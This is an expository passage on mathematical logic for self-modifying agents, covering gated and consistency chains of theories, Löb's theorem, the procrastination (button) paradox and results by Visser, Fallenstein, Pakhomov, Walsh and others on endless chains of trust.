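The contents of D_4 and later theories make no difference, because D_3 no longer trusts any of them. More generally, if the gate first fails at N, then D_0 is T_N, an ordinary theory from Feferman's progression. An agent that started with D_0 would be on a countdown of N steps.

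### Why the gated chain is consistent

A short proof credited to Jacob Hilton uses this to show that the gated chain is consistent if ZF is. The first half of the proof takes place inside ZF.

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent. Then the gate fails somewhere, and there is a smallest N at which it does.
2. So D_N is PA, D_(N−1) is T_1, and so on up to D_0, which is T_N.
3. ZF proves that every T_n is consistent, because it can show that all their axioms are true of the natural numbers. So D_0 is consistent.

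ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D_0 is consistent", whose contrapositive is "if D_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". The second half of the argument takes place outside ZF.

4. Suppose D_0 is inconsistent. Then it has a proof of 0 = 1, and ZF can check that proof, so ZF proves that D_0 is inconsistent.
5. Combined with the first half, this gives a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent.
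6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, D_0 is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. Each D_n proves that D_(n+1) is consistent. If D_(n+1) were inconsistent, D_n would also prove that, by checking the contradiction, so D_n would be inconsistent as well.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper has a longer proof, in PA extended with a truth predicate for arithmetic, that traces falsehoods along the chain. Suppose D_0 proves 0 = 1. That proof has a first false line, which must be one of the axioms about D_1, since the axioms of PA are true and logical inference preserves truth. The axiom can be false only if ψ(0) holds and D_1 proves something false. The same reasoning about D_1 shows that ψ(1) holds and D_2 proves something false. By induction, ψ(n) holds for every n, so ZF is consistent. If D_0 were inconsistent, the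 extended theory would therefore prove Con(ZF). ZF proves every arithmetical statement that this theory does, so ZF would again prove its own consistency.

A comment on *Waterfall Truth Predicates* extends Hilton's argument in the case of a chain of truth predicates, and the same extension works for the gated chain. If ZF is inconsistent, the first half of the proof shows that D_0 is consistent. If ZF is consistent, the second half shows that D_0 is consistent, and ZF can also carry out this half. ZF therefore proves unconditionally that D_0 is consistent, so an agent that uses ZF and has a Π1 goal can license a successor that uses D_0. This successor can begin an endless line of successors.

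The gate can refer to the chain itself. Fallenstein suggests this for the consistency chain, in which each theory asserts only that the next is consistent, and the idea also works here. Let ψ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in D_0". If D_0 were inconsistent, this gate would first fail at some N, and D_0 would have the same theorems as T_N. But if PA is sound, T_N is consistent, so D_0 must be consistent too. The argument needs no assumption about set theory.

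### Other versions of the device

Demski used the same gate to repair the chain of truth predicates, so that the axioms for True_n apply only if ψ(n) holds. Here the levels beyond the first failure matter, because all the predicates belong to one theory. A commenter therefore proposed changing ψ(n) to "no number up to n is the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", so that if ψ fails for some n, it also fails for every larger n.

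With this change, Hilton's method yields a model. Working in ZFC, suppose ZFC is inconsistent and the gate first fails at N. Let True_N and all later predicates apply to nothing. Then let True_(N−1) apply to the true sentences that use only later predicates, do the same for True_(N−2), and continue down to True_0. All the axioms hold in this model, and the rest of the proof is as before. The commenter left open how to determine which predicates a sentence uses. The wording doesn't always show this, because a sentence can refer to True_m "for every m above 5".

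Łełyk and Walsh attribute the device to Visser, whose paper dates from April 1988, 25 years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on self-modifying agents. Visser defined an endless sequence of consistent theories, each containing PA and proving the whole soundness schema of the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's reconstruction, the nth theory asserts the soundness of the next one as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, and the proof of consistency is essentially Hilton's. They replace PA with a weaker theory of arithmetic and obtain the self-reference from the diagonal lemma, where Visser used the recursion theorem.

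### What a descendant loses

Each theory in the gated chain proves fewer theorems and has lower consistency strength than the one before, as full trust requires. The losses stay small, however, because every theory in the chain contains T_k for every finite k. Every D_n contains PA. Since D_n trusts D_(n+1), which also contains PA, D_n can prove PA sound, so it contains T_1. Every D_n therefore trusts a theory that contains T_1, so it contains T_2, and the same argument gives each later T_k. The millionth descendant of an agent that starts with D_0 can still prove Goodstein's theorem and the consistency of T_1000, whereas an agent that starts with T_1000 has descendants that cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

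All the D_n also have the same proof-theoretic ordinal. Fallenstein's discussion of the consistency chain provides part of the explanation. A theory's ordinal is at least as large as that of any theory it contains, so the ordinals never rise along the chain. They can fall only finitely many times, so they are eventually constant.

In the gated chain the theories' ordinals are equal from the start, but the reason makes the agreement less impressive. Every D_n proves that the gate fails somewhere, which is false if ZF is consistent. Any computable well-ordering of the numbers can be restricted to the numbers below the first failure. D_n proves that only finitely many numbers remain, and hence that the restricted ordering is a well-ordering. In fact the gate never fails, so all the numbers remain. Every D_n therefore proves that some ordering of each computable length is a well-ordering, and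 so has the largest ordinal the definition allows. For these theories the ordinal doesn't measure how much sound mathematics an agent can do. A better guide is that each D_n contains every T_k.

### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss four abilities we would expect a rational agent to have but which Löb's theorem makes difficult to achieve. The gated chain provides two of them.

A chain in which each theory D_n trusts D_(n+1) allows endless succession, since every agent can license another and none falls below a fixed level of strength. It also provides coherent quantified belief, which means that an agent that can prove each instance of a claim to be provable should be able to accept the claim itself. PA fails this test on Goodstein's theorem because it can prove that each instance is provable but can't prove the theorem, whereas an agent that uses D_n can. If D_n proves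 "for every x, D_(n+1) proves φ(x)", it can conclude "for every x, φ(x)" from its trust in D_(n+1). The agent can make this inference only from proofs in the next theory, since making it from proofs in D_n itself would give D_n its own soundness schema.

The agent still cannot approve its own code. An agent that uses D_7 can license a program that differs from it in a single digit, but not an exact copy. The long countdown from T_n had the same problem. In the gated chain the number goes up, so it never runs out, but the agent still has to change it. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* calls this "a kind of illusion of self-trust".

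The agent also doesn't treat outside theorem provers as it treats itself. If the AI in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses D_7, it can rely on any prover that uses PA, one of the finite levels T_k, or D_8 and beyond. This improves on an AI that uses PA, which can't rely on a prover that also uses PA. But the AI and a prover that both use D_7 still can't rely on each other. If the prover uses D_6, it can rely on the AI, but the AI can't rely on it.

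An agent has the same problem trusting its own past conclusions. Suppose an agent at D_7 records that it has found a proof, then hands over to a successor at D_8. The parent trusted the successor, but the successor's theory doesn't prove the parent's theory sound, so the record alone is not enough. Keeping the proof doesn't always help either, because it may use an axiom that D_8 lacks. For instance, D_7 proves that D_8 is consistent, and the successor can read that proof but can't accept its conclusion.

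Unlike a countdown from a very large number, the gated chain doesn't require the designers to choose how long the line of successors can be, and it keeps every descendant's theory much stronger than PA. The countdown, however, has the advantage of using only true axioms.

### Whether D_0 makes the others useless

D_0 contains every other theory in the chain. In the exchange with Fallenstein described earlier, a commenter took this kind of containment to mean that the other theories were useless. The commenter also thought that no program could list such a sequence, so no machine could use it. Fallenstein replied that the discussion was about sequences that a program can list. The commenter had in mind sequences of true theories, and the D_n are not such a sequence. But the gated chain still shows that a computable sequence with full trust is possible, because one short program lists the axioms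 of D_n for any given n.

The commenter's first objection is right about a theorem prover that nobody will ever replace. Such a prover should use D_0, which proves the most of any D_n. But a self-modifying agent that uses D_0 needs D_1 for its successor, even though D_1 proves nothing that D_0 doesn't, because D_0 can prove that D_1 is sound but can't prove its own soundness.

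## Why an endless chain of full trust must prove falsehoods

The gated chain is consistent if ZF is, but as Fallenstein points out, its theories are not sound, because every D_n proves that ZF is inconsistent. The gate blocks the argument that derives 0 = 1 in the plain chain, but it doesn't block this proof, which uses Löb's theorem in much the same way.

### What D_0 proves about ZF

Let S be the statement "for some n, the gate ψ(n) fails". Since ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, S means that ZF is inconsistent. Let X be the statement "for every n, D_n proves S".

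1. Assume that PA proves X.
2. Every D_n contains PA, so every D_n proves X. In particular, D_n proves "D_(n+1) proves S".
3. D_n has the axiom "if ψ(n), then if D_(n+1) proves S, then S". With line 2, D_n proves "if ψ(n), then S".
4. D_n also proves "if ψ(n) fails, then S", because S says only that the gate fails somewhere.
5. So D_n proves S. This works for every n, which is what X says.

PA can carry out these steps, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. Since PA is sound, X is true, and every theory in the gated chain, including D_0, proves that ZF is inconsistent.

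This time the argument goes through in PA without a proof of whether the gate holds. If it holds, S can be derived in D_n from the fact that D_(n+1) proves S, and if it fails, S is true anyway.

The five steps work with any checkable condition as the gate in place of ψ(n), and every theory in the resulting chain proves that the condition fails somewhere. If the gate tests for contradictions in D_0, then D_0 proves its own inconsistency. Visser's chain has a gate of almost the same form, and Łełyk and Walsh note that its theories also prove false Σ1 statements.

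### What an agent using D_0 would believe

Suppose a program tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts if it finds the code of a contradiction in ZF. An agent that uses D_0 can prove that the program halts, and therefore that ZF contains a contradiction. But it can also prove of each particular number that the program does not halt there, because PA can decode the number and check.

Logicians call a theory like this ω-inconsistent. It need not prove 0 = 1, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the individual checks. D_0 has only nonstandard models, in which the gate fails at an element larger than every ordinary number.

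The agent also expects its own line of successors to end. D_0 proves that the gate first fails at some N, and that D_0 has the same theorems as T_N. So the agent concludes that it is on a countdown of N steps. It can show that N is larger than any number it checks, such as a million, but it still believes that N exists. If ZF is consistent, there is no such N, and the line can go on forever.

These beliefs can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, and it can connect the button to the program above so that the button is pressed when the program halts. If the agent's model of the world lets the program run as long as it needs, D_0 proves that this action achieves the goal. The agent may then connect the button and turn to other things, and the button will never be pressed.

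### The button paradox

A different construction might seem able to avoid these errors. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that none can.

*Theorem.* Let E_0, E_1, E_2, … be an endless sequence of theories that contain PA and that a program can list. If each theory fully trusts the next, then every theory in the sequence proves a false statement.

Yudkowsky presented the result in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note released with MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). The example again involves agents that want a button pressed but don't care when, but now there is an endless line of them, one for each moment. Agent n uses E_n and presses the button unless E_n proves that some later agent will.

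On an ascending progression, the agent that uses T_0 presses the button if no earlier agent has. But the sequence E_0, E_1, E_2, … has no last theory, so every agent can leave the button to its successor for the same reason. Fallenstein and Soares compare this to a person who always plans to do some piece of work later.

To make the argument formal, write press(n) for "agent n presses the button" and later(n) for "some agent after agent n presses the button". The agents' rule is:

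*press(n) holds exactly when E_n does not prove later(n).*

The rule is circular because later(n) is about which agents press. The diagonal lemma gives a formula press for which PA proves that the rule holds for every n. The agents are idealised, since what they do depends on whether a proof exists, however long it would take to find.

E_n can now prove each of the following.

1. If agent n+1 presses, then later(n).
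2. If agent n+1 does not press, then E_(n+1) proves later(n+1), by the rule.
3. If E_(n+1) proves later(n+1), then later(n+1), by the soundness schema of E_(n+1).
4. If later(n+1), then later(n), because any agent after agent n+1 is also after agent n.
5. So later(n), whether or not agent n+1 presses.

Every E_n therefore proves later(n), so by the rule, no agent ever presses the button. This makes every later(n) false, so each theory in the sequence has proved a false statement.

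The agents cannot correct the mistake by checking on one another. E_0 can prove that E_1 proves later(1), because that proof is finite, and therefore that agent 1 will not press. It can do the same for any other particular agent. But E_0 also proves that some agent will press. Similarly, D_0 proves that the search for a contradiction in ZF will halt, although the search never halts at any number one can name.

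### The form of the false statement

"The button gets pressed at some time" is ordinarily a Σ1 statement, but it is more complex in the paradox, where pressing depends on whether a proof exists. "Agent m presses" means "for every k, k is not the code of a proof of later(m) in E_m", which is Π1. later(n) means that some agent m > n presses, so it has the form "for some m, for every k, a checkable fact holds", which is Σ2.

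The argument uses trust only in line 3, for the single statement later(n+1), so a weaker kind of trust is enough to cause the problem. If each theory trusts the next about Σ2 statements and nothing more complicated, every theory in the sequence still proves a false Σ2 statement. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*.

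Some chains also prove simpler falsehoods. The gated chain proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is a false Σ1 statement if ZF is consistent. But no consistent chain can prove a false Π1 statement, because PA refutes every such statement.

### Whether the theories can identify their successors

The agents' rule contains "E_n proves", so the proof needs a formula of arithmetic that picks out the nth theory. It also needs E_n to prove the soundness of the theory that this formula picks out for n+1. Otherwise, lines 2 and 3 might be about different lists of axioms, and the argument would fail between them.

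In the online exchange with Fallenstein, the commenter objected that Yudkowsky had relied on such a definition in his note without saying so, and that a sequence of theories need not have one. Fallenstein agreed, and the commenter accepted that any sequence an AI used would have to be definable.

The objection is mathematically correct, because there are endless chains of full trust in which every theory is sound. They come from certain computable orderings that contain endless descents, though no program could follow such a descent, even if it could look up every truth of arithmetic. One can build a progression along such an ordering in which each theory consists of PA and the soundness schemas of all the theories below it.

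1. Suppose one of these theories proves a falsehood.
2. Then one of its axioms is false. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom concerns a lower theory, which must also prove a falsehood.
3. The same reasoning applies to the lower theory, so the falsehoods continue downward without end.
4. A program that could look up arithmetical truths could search for these falsehoods and follow them down, but the ordering has no descent that such a program can follow.
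5. So every theory in the progression is sound.

The theories along any of the endless descents then form a chain in which each fully trusts the next. But nobody could build agents that use this chain, because each parent would have to choose its successor's theory, and no program can keep choosing correctly.

The assumption holds automatically for any chain that a program can produce. Suppose a program receives n and outputs the code that lists the axioms of E_n. The statement "on input 8, the program outputs this code" is Σ1, so if it is true, PA proves it by working through the computation. Since E_7 contains PA, it also proves which theory comes next. Łełyk and Walsh make the same point about every sequence that a program can list. For other sequences, they have to distinguish proving that a particular theory is sound from proving that "the next theory in the sequence" is sound, because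 a theory may prove the first but not the second.

The designers might let each agent choose its successor's theory after studying its surroundings, instead of fixing the sequence in advance. The theorem still applies if the agents and their surroundings follow rules that a program can compute. A simulation of the whole history will then output the theories one by one, and PA can verify each step.

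### Why an ordinary agent presses the button

Now suppose every agent in the line uses PA. Lines 1, 2 and 4 of the argument still work, but line 3 would require PA to prove that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent therefore cannot complete the argument for leaving the button alone.

The first agent also has no other way to prove that a later agent will press the button. PA can prove, using Löb's theorem, that each agent in this line presses exactly when PA is consistent. A proof in PA that some later agent will press would therefore prove Con(PA), which PA cannot do. So the first agent presses the button.

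Fallenstein and Soares work through a version with a single agent that uses ZFC and can either press a button or wait. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the agent's policy will achieve at the next moment, when it faces the same choice. The agent presses by default, and waits only if it has a proof that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing.

Suppose the agent's theory contained its own soundness schema. At the next moment the agent will either press the button, which is worth 1, or wait because it has proved that waiting is worth at least 1. The schema lets the agent trust such a proof, so it can conclude that its policy is worth at least 1 in both cases, and therefore that waiting now is too. The agent would then wait at every moment. But the value of waiting was defined only as the value of what the agent does next, which is to wait again, so the calculation never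 includes a moment when the agent presses the button.

ZFC has no such schema, so the agent follows its default and presses. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox does not come back.

They also doubt that the paradox is limited to formal proofs, because the informal reasoning behind it requires only enough trust in a successor's judgment. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem.

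However, this protection is crude, because the obstacle prevents a harmless delay for the same reason that it prevents an endless one. In the line of agents that use PA, the second agent would press the button if the first one left it alone. The first agent could therefore leave the button for a moment without harm, perhaps to do something more urgent, but it cannot prove this.

### How much the falsehoods matter

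Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set the gated chain aside. In the exchange with the commenter, Fallenstein also did not want to use an unsound theory and pointed instead to the consistency chain, whose axioms are all true if ZFC is consistent.

In a later discussion of the paradox, one commenter asked whether endless postponement could lead to bad actions in any real, finite setting. Infinite situations seemed unlikely to this commenter, and so many systems of reasoning fail on them that one more failure was hard to worry about. Another commenter observed that the button gets pressed if the line of agents has to end, for instance because the universe is finite.

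Suppose there is a deadline, and agent 1000 is the last agent that can press the button. That agent cannot leave the task to a successor, so it presses the button if no earlier agent has. More generally, a claim about what a computable process will do before a known deadline is checkable, and a consistent theory that contains PA proves no false checkable statements. An agent that uses D_0 will therefore not wrongly prove that a program finishes within a year, even though it wrongly proves that the search for a contradiction in ZF eventually finishes.

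Those who take the paradox seriously reply that people can easily handle the infinite case, since anyone can see that the button will never be pressed if every agent leaves it to the next. A formal system that cannot show this has not captured how people reason about such cases, which makes it harder to be confident about the rest of its reasoning. Goals without a deadline are not unusual either. One participant in the discussion asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Someone who answers no has a goal about an unlimited future, and an agent with that goal would have to reason about the kind of statements that these theories get wrong.

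The gated chain's false theorem also causes a problem that does not depend on an infinite future. The designers of an agent that uses PA can later add Con(ZF) to its axioms, so that it can trust ZF about Π1 statements. Adding Con(ZF) to D_0 would produce a contradiction, because D_0 already proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that uses D_0 also concludes that ZF proves every statement. If a theorem prover that uses ZF reported that some piece of software would never crash, the agent would have no reason to believe it, although the report would be correct if ZF is consistent.

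The designers could move this error away from ordinary mathematics by choosing a gate that tests for contradictions in a much stronger set theory. The agent might then have no false beliefs about ZF, but it would still prove that the stronger theory is inconsistent. Its designers could never correct this by adding an axiom that the stronger theory is consistent, because that would make the agent's axioms contradictory.

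## Keeping the theories true by trusting fewer statements

In the button argument, each theory trusts the next about the statement that a later agent will press the button. That statement is Σ2 there, because whether an agent presses depends on whether a proof exists. In December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein avoided the argument by having each theory assert only that the next one is consistent. In their consistency chain, which Fallenstein describes in the workshop note, C_n consists of PA and a single axiom:

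*if ψ(n), then C_(n+1) is consistent.*

Here the gate ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can verify ψ(7) by calculation, so C_7 proves that C_8 is consistent. Because proving a theory consistent amounts to trusting its Π1 theorems, an agent that uses C_7 can rely on every Π1 theorem of C_8.

### Why the axioms are true

Hilton's argument for the gated chain, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas, also shows that every C_n is consistent if ZFC is.

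Consistency was not enough for the gated chain, because its axioms state that whatever the next theory proves is true, and a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. The special axiom of C_n states only that C_(n+1) is consistent, which Hilton's argument has just established. The axioms of PA are also true, so every C_n is sound.

The argument by which every D_n proves ZF inconsistent does not work here. It needs each theory to infer "some gate fails" from the fact that the next theory proves it, but that statement is Σ1, and C_n trusts C_(n+1) only about Π1 statements. C_0 cannot prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because that is false, and it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, because ZFC proves all of C_0's theorems. The designers can therefore add Con(ZFC) later without causing a contradiction. PA plus Con(ZFC) proves the special axiom of every C_n, so a person who accepts PA and the consistency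 of ZFC needs no further assumption to accept every C_n.

Soundness also keeps these agents from delaying forever. Suppose the agents in line for the button use C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on. If none of them ever pressed it, each theory would have proved the false statement that a later agent will press it. Sound theories can't prove false statements, so at least one agent presses the button.

### What each successor gives up

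C_n proves everything that C_(n+1) does, because the special axiom of C_(n+1) is a Π1 statement and C_n trusts C_(n+1) about such statements. C_n also proves that C_(n+1) is consistent, which C_(n+1) cannot prove. The theories therefore get strictly weaker along the chain.

Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited. As in the gated chain, the proof-theoretic ordinals never rise and cannot fall forever, so from some number n_0 on, all the theories have the same ordinal. This holds for any sensible definition of the ordinal, but the argument does not determine how large n_0 is.

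Fallenstein conjectured that every C_n has the same proof-theoretic ordinal as PA, ε0, but had not had time to check. The conjecture is correct under the standard definition, because C_n is PA plus one true statement of arithmetic, and adding such a statement to a theory never changes its ordinal. The finer measure that counts consistency steps would rank every C_n above PA.

The same fact limits what the agents can prove. Every C_n proves that PA is consistent, that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, and so on for any finite number of steps. But Goodstein's theorem does not follow from PA and true Π1 statements, so no C_n proves it, although every D_n does. Designers who want agents that can prove more can build the same kind of chain on a stronger base, for example by replacing PA with ZFC and letting the gate test a set theory stronger than ZFC.

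### Which goals qualify

To license a successor, an agent needs to trust it about statements of the form "if the agent takes action b, the goal is achieved". Such statements are Π1 if the goal is Π1 and a bounded calculation can determine whether the agent takes b. The table assumes a world that a program can simulate.

| Goal | Form | Can C_n license a successor for it? |
|---|---|---|
| the world is not destroyed at any time | Π1 | yes |
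| the button is pressed before step 1000 | checkable | yes |
| both of these | Π1 | yes |
| the button is pressed some day | Σ1 | no |
| every request eventually gets an answer | Π2 | no |
| from some day on, the lights are always lit | Σ2 | no |

For the goal "the button is pressed some day", the agent can press the button itself, but it cannot trust even plain PA about Σ1 statements, which it would need to do to rely on a successor. For each number, PA proves the Σ1 statement that the number's Goodstein sequence reaches 0. If C_n trusted PA about Σ1 statements, it would therefore prove Goodstein's theorem, which it doesn't.

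A deadline makes the goal checkable, but the deadline has to be a definite number. The goal "the button is pressed before this program halts" is Π1, because at each step one can check whether the program has halted without anyone having pressed the button. But if the program never halts, the agent achieves the goal by doing nothing.

Whether the statement is Π1 also depends on the form of the action. If the action is a policy such as "never open the valve", no finite calculation can confirm that the agent follows it forever. The statement "if the agent never opens the valve, the world is never destroyed" therefore need not be Π1, although the goal is. The agent can avoid this by treating the installation of a particular program as the action.

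### Comparing expected utilities

Many agents weigh outcomes instead of pursuing a single all-or-nothing goal. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put one common type of these agents into the permitted form. The agent takes an action's expected utility at each future step t, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight γ_t, and adds up the results. The weights shrink fast enough that their total c is finite. The agent may take an action only if it can prove that the action's sum is at least as large as the fallback policy's.

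Both sums are infinite, so no finite calculation produces either one exactly. But after any number of steps, the agent can calculate two bounds:

- the most the action could still be worth, assuming it earns 1 at every later step
- the least the fallback could be worth, assuming it earns 0 at every later step

As each calculation covers more steps, the upper bound for the action falls towards the action's true value, and the lower bound for the fallback rises towards the fallback's true value. If the action is worse than the fallback, its upper bound eventually drops below the fallback's lower bound; otherwise it never does. So "the action is at least as good as the fallback" is equivalent to "for every T and T′, the action's upper bound after T steps is at least the fallback's lower bound after T′ steps".

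The weight remaining after T steps is c minus the weights already used, so a program can check each comparison if the utilities, the weights and c are rational numbers it can compute. The whole statement is therefore Π1.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. The fallback earns 1/2 at every step, so it is worth 1/2. Action A earns 0 once and then 1 forever, which is also worth 1/2. Action B earns 0 twice and then 1 forever, which is worth 1/4.

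| Steps calculated | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B | Lower bound for the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 7/16 |

After two steps, B's upper bound is below the fallback's lower bound, which rules B out. No calculation ever rules out A.

The words "at least as good" are essential because an agent that uses C_n can trust its successor's proofs that an action does no worse than the fallback, but not its proofs that an action does better. "Strictly better than the fallback" is a Σ1 statement, because a finite calculation can confirm it, but no finite calculation can refute it when the two sums are equal.

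Discounting also changes what the agent wants. With these weights, everything after the first hundred steps counts for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total, so the agent would sacrifice almost nothing now to save the world from destruction at step 101. Smaller discounts postpone this effect but don't remove it. Someone who wants the world never to be destroyed would do better to use that goal directly, since it is already Π1.

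### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Logicians have studied chains in which each theory trusts the next about more than Π1 statements. A theory is 1-consistent if it contradicts no true Π1 statement, and 2-consistent if it contradicts no true Π2 statement.

| What each theory proves about the next | Statements on which it can trust the next | Can a program list an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
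| it is consistent | Π1 | yes |
| it is 1-consistent | Π1, Σ1 and Π2 | yes |
| it is 2-consistent | all of these, Σ2 and Π3 | no, if the theories are 2-consistent |

The first row goes back to a question from Gaifman, which Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay answered. Łełyk and Walsh state the answer as a theorem with two parts. The first is that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories containing PA in which each theory proves the next consistent. The second is the limit described earlier, that PA cannot prove in a single statement that every theory in a chain of consistent theories proves the next consistent.

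The consistency chain has this limitation. If the gate failed at some N, C_N would have the same theorems as PA, which cannot prove any extension of itself consistent. So an agent that could prove every link in the chain holds could conclude that the gate never fails, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. Neither PA nor C_0 proves this. An agent that uses C_0 can verify any particular link but cannot prove that its line of successors has no end. An agent that uses D_0 wrongly proves that its line will end.

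Pakhomov and Walsh proved the results in the other two rows. Their argument against 2-consistency shows why the boundary is there. Suppose a program lists a chain of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent.

1. "For every n, the nth theory proves the next one 2-consistent" is a true Π2 statement, because it says that for every n there is a proof. It remains true if we remove the first theory and renumber the rest.
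2. The first theory is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this statement about the shortened chain.
3. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent. It is therefore consistent with the claim that the shortened chain is another chain of the same kind.
4. So a weak theory of arithmetic plus the axiom "such a chain exists" proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent, and no such chain exists.

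Step 2 fails for 1-consistent theories because they can contradict a true Π2 statement. The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay fills this gap with the extra assumption that PA proves the statement about the whole chain.

### A countdown from a number that does not exist

Pakhomov and Walsh's 1-consistency chain uses two theories weaker than PA. Elementary arithmetic (EA) has induction only for checkable statements, and IΣ2 has it only for statements up to the level of Σ2. The nth theory in the chain is EA plus this axiom:

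*some p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 statement, and one can add trust about Π2 statements to EA p − n times in a row and still have a theory whose Π2 theorems are true.*

The axiom describes a countdown from p with p − n steps left. EA can prove, by checking each number up to n, that none of them codes a proof of a false Σ1 statement. The nth theory therefore proves that p is larger than n, so at least one step is left. That step lets it prove the next theory 1-consistent.

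IΣ2 is sound, so p does not exist and the countdown never ends. The axiom is false, and the theories prove the false Σ2 statement that IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 statement. But Pakhomov and Walsh show that all the chain's Σ1 and Π2 theorems are true, so an agent that used the chain would never wrongly prove that the button will be pressed some day.

Łełyk and Walsh give a general construction that makes the false axiom unnecessary. With PA as the base, their nth theory is PA plus the statement that, if every Σ1 statement with a proof up to n in a certain stronger theory is true, then the next theory is 1-consistent. The stronger theory is sound, so this condition always holds and every theory in the chain is 1-consistent. The added axioms are therefore true, and these theories are sound for the same reason as the C_n. In principle, an agent can use this chain to license successors for the goal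 "the button is pressed some day".

### Whether a bounded agent could pass the gate

Passing the gate is easy in the consistency chain because the agent only decodes one number and checks one alleged proof, and this work grows only moderately with the number of digits in n. A 1-consistency chain requires the agent to confirm the conclusions of other proofs. For example, IΣ2 has a short proof that the Goodstein sequence starting at 4 reaches 0, but no physical machine could confirm this by computing the sequence. The agent may find a shorter proof in this case, but a variant of the button argument shows that no shortcut works for the whole chain.

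The button argument also applies to any 1-consistency chain built on PA if the nth agent has a time limit f(n), where f is a function that PA can prove always has a value. Each agent presses the button unless it finds, within its limit, a proof that a later agent will. A program can determine what each agent does, so "a later agent presses" is a Σ1 statement instead of the Σ2 statement in the original argument, and 1-consistency provides enough trust.

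If every agent had enough time to prove the next theory 1-consistent and finish the argument, they would all wait. Every theory would then have proved a false Σ1 statement, which a 1-consistent theory cannot do. So some agent in the line runs out of time whichever function f the designers choose, even if the limits grow like ever taller towers of exponents.

The difficult cases arise only after very many decisions, however. With the usual coding, a proof of a hundred symbols has a code larger than 10³⁰, so an agent that makes 10²⁴ decisions never reaches it. The gate presents no difficulty for that many decisions, but an ascending progression starting at T_n with n = 10²⁴ would last just as long and provide full trust. The 1-consistency chain continues after any such countdown ends, but its licensing proofs eventually become too long for any physical machine to find.

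### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and V. Yu. Shavrukov asked whether a 2-consistency chain becomes possible if a program may look up answers that it cannot compute, such as whether other programs halt. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on whether the description of the chain specifies the axioms of the nth theory or a program that lists them.

| What the description specifies | 2-consistency chain exists | No such chain exists |
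|---|---|---|
| the axioms of the nth theory | for some Π1 description | for any Σ1 description |
| a program that lists the nth theory | for some Π2 description | for any Σ2 description |

These results require each theory to prove that whatever fits the description of the next theory is 2-consistent. Looking up whether programs halt yields only Σ2 descriptions, so by the second row, choosing which programs to look up doesn't help. Łełyk and Walsh find the same pattern for higher levels of consistency.

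The chains that do exist would not help an agent build a successor. In the Π1 case, each theory is equivalent to the base theory plus one sentence, which is easy to write down. But the parent trusts "the theory that fits the description for n + 1", and cannot always prove that the axioms it is about to install fit that description. To prove this, it would need to confirm that certain Σ2 statements are true, which no search can do in general.

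Even these chains disappear when the trust extends to statements about all sets of numbers, such as "this ordering is a well-ordering". Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless sequence of theories extending ACA_0 in which every theory is right about all such statements and proves that the next one is too. Trust of this kind therefore requires a countdown, whether or not a program can list the sequence. The result resembles Alexander's limit on agents that know which notations are genuine.

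### Whether a more natural chain exists

The consistency chain's axioms are true, but nobody would have thought of them except to build such a chain. According to Walsh, the theories that mathematicians arrive at in practice, called natural theories, appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength, even when they come from unrelated subjects. If this is right, an agent restricted to natural theories can have only a finite line of successors, because consistency strength falls at every step. Nobody has been able to turn the observation into a theorem, because "natural theory" has no precise definition.

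In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, Hamkins (2025) looks for natural counterexamples. One uses a cautious program for listing the axioms of ZFC. It lists them as usual, but stops if it finds a proof, from the axioms listed so far, that ZFC is inconsistent, even if it hasn't found an actual contradiction. A doubly cautious program also stops if it finds a proof in ZFC that such a proof exists, and repeating this step gives triply cautious programs and beyond.

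If ZFC and the consistency statements above it are true, none of these programs stops, and they all list exactly the axioms of ZFC. But the base theory cannot prove this, and the consistency strengths of the lists descend without end. Hamkins argues that the lists are natural because a person writing down the axioms would also pause on finding a proof from them that they are inconsistent. The rule also applies the implicit commitment thesis in reverse, since under it one stops accepting a theory that proves its own inconsistency.

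However, these lists do not give an agent a line of successors. The parent's theory must prove the successor's theory consistent, and lower consistency strength does not guarantee this. ZFC cannot prove the cautious list consistent. The list contains the same axioms as ZFC, so if ZFC proved the list consistent, the list would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

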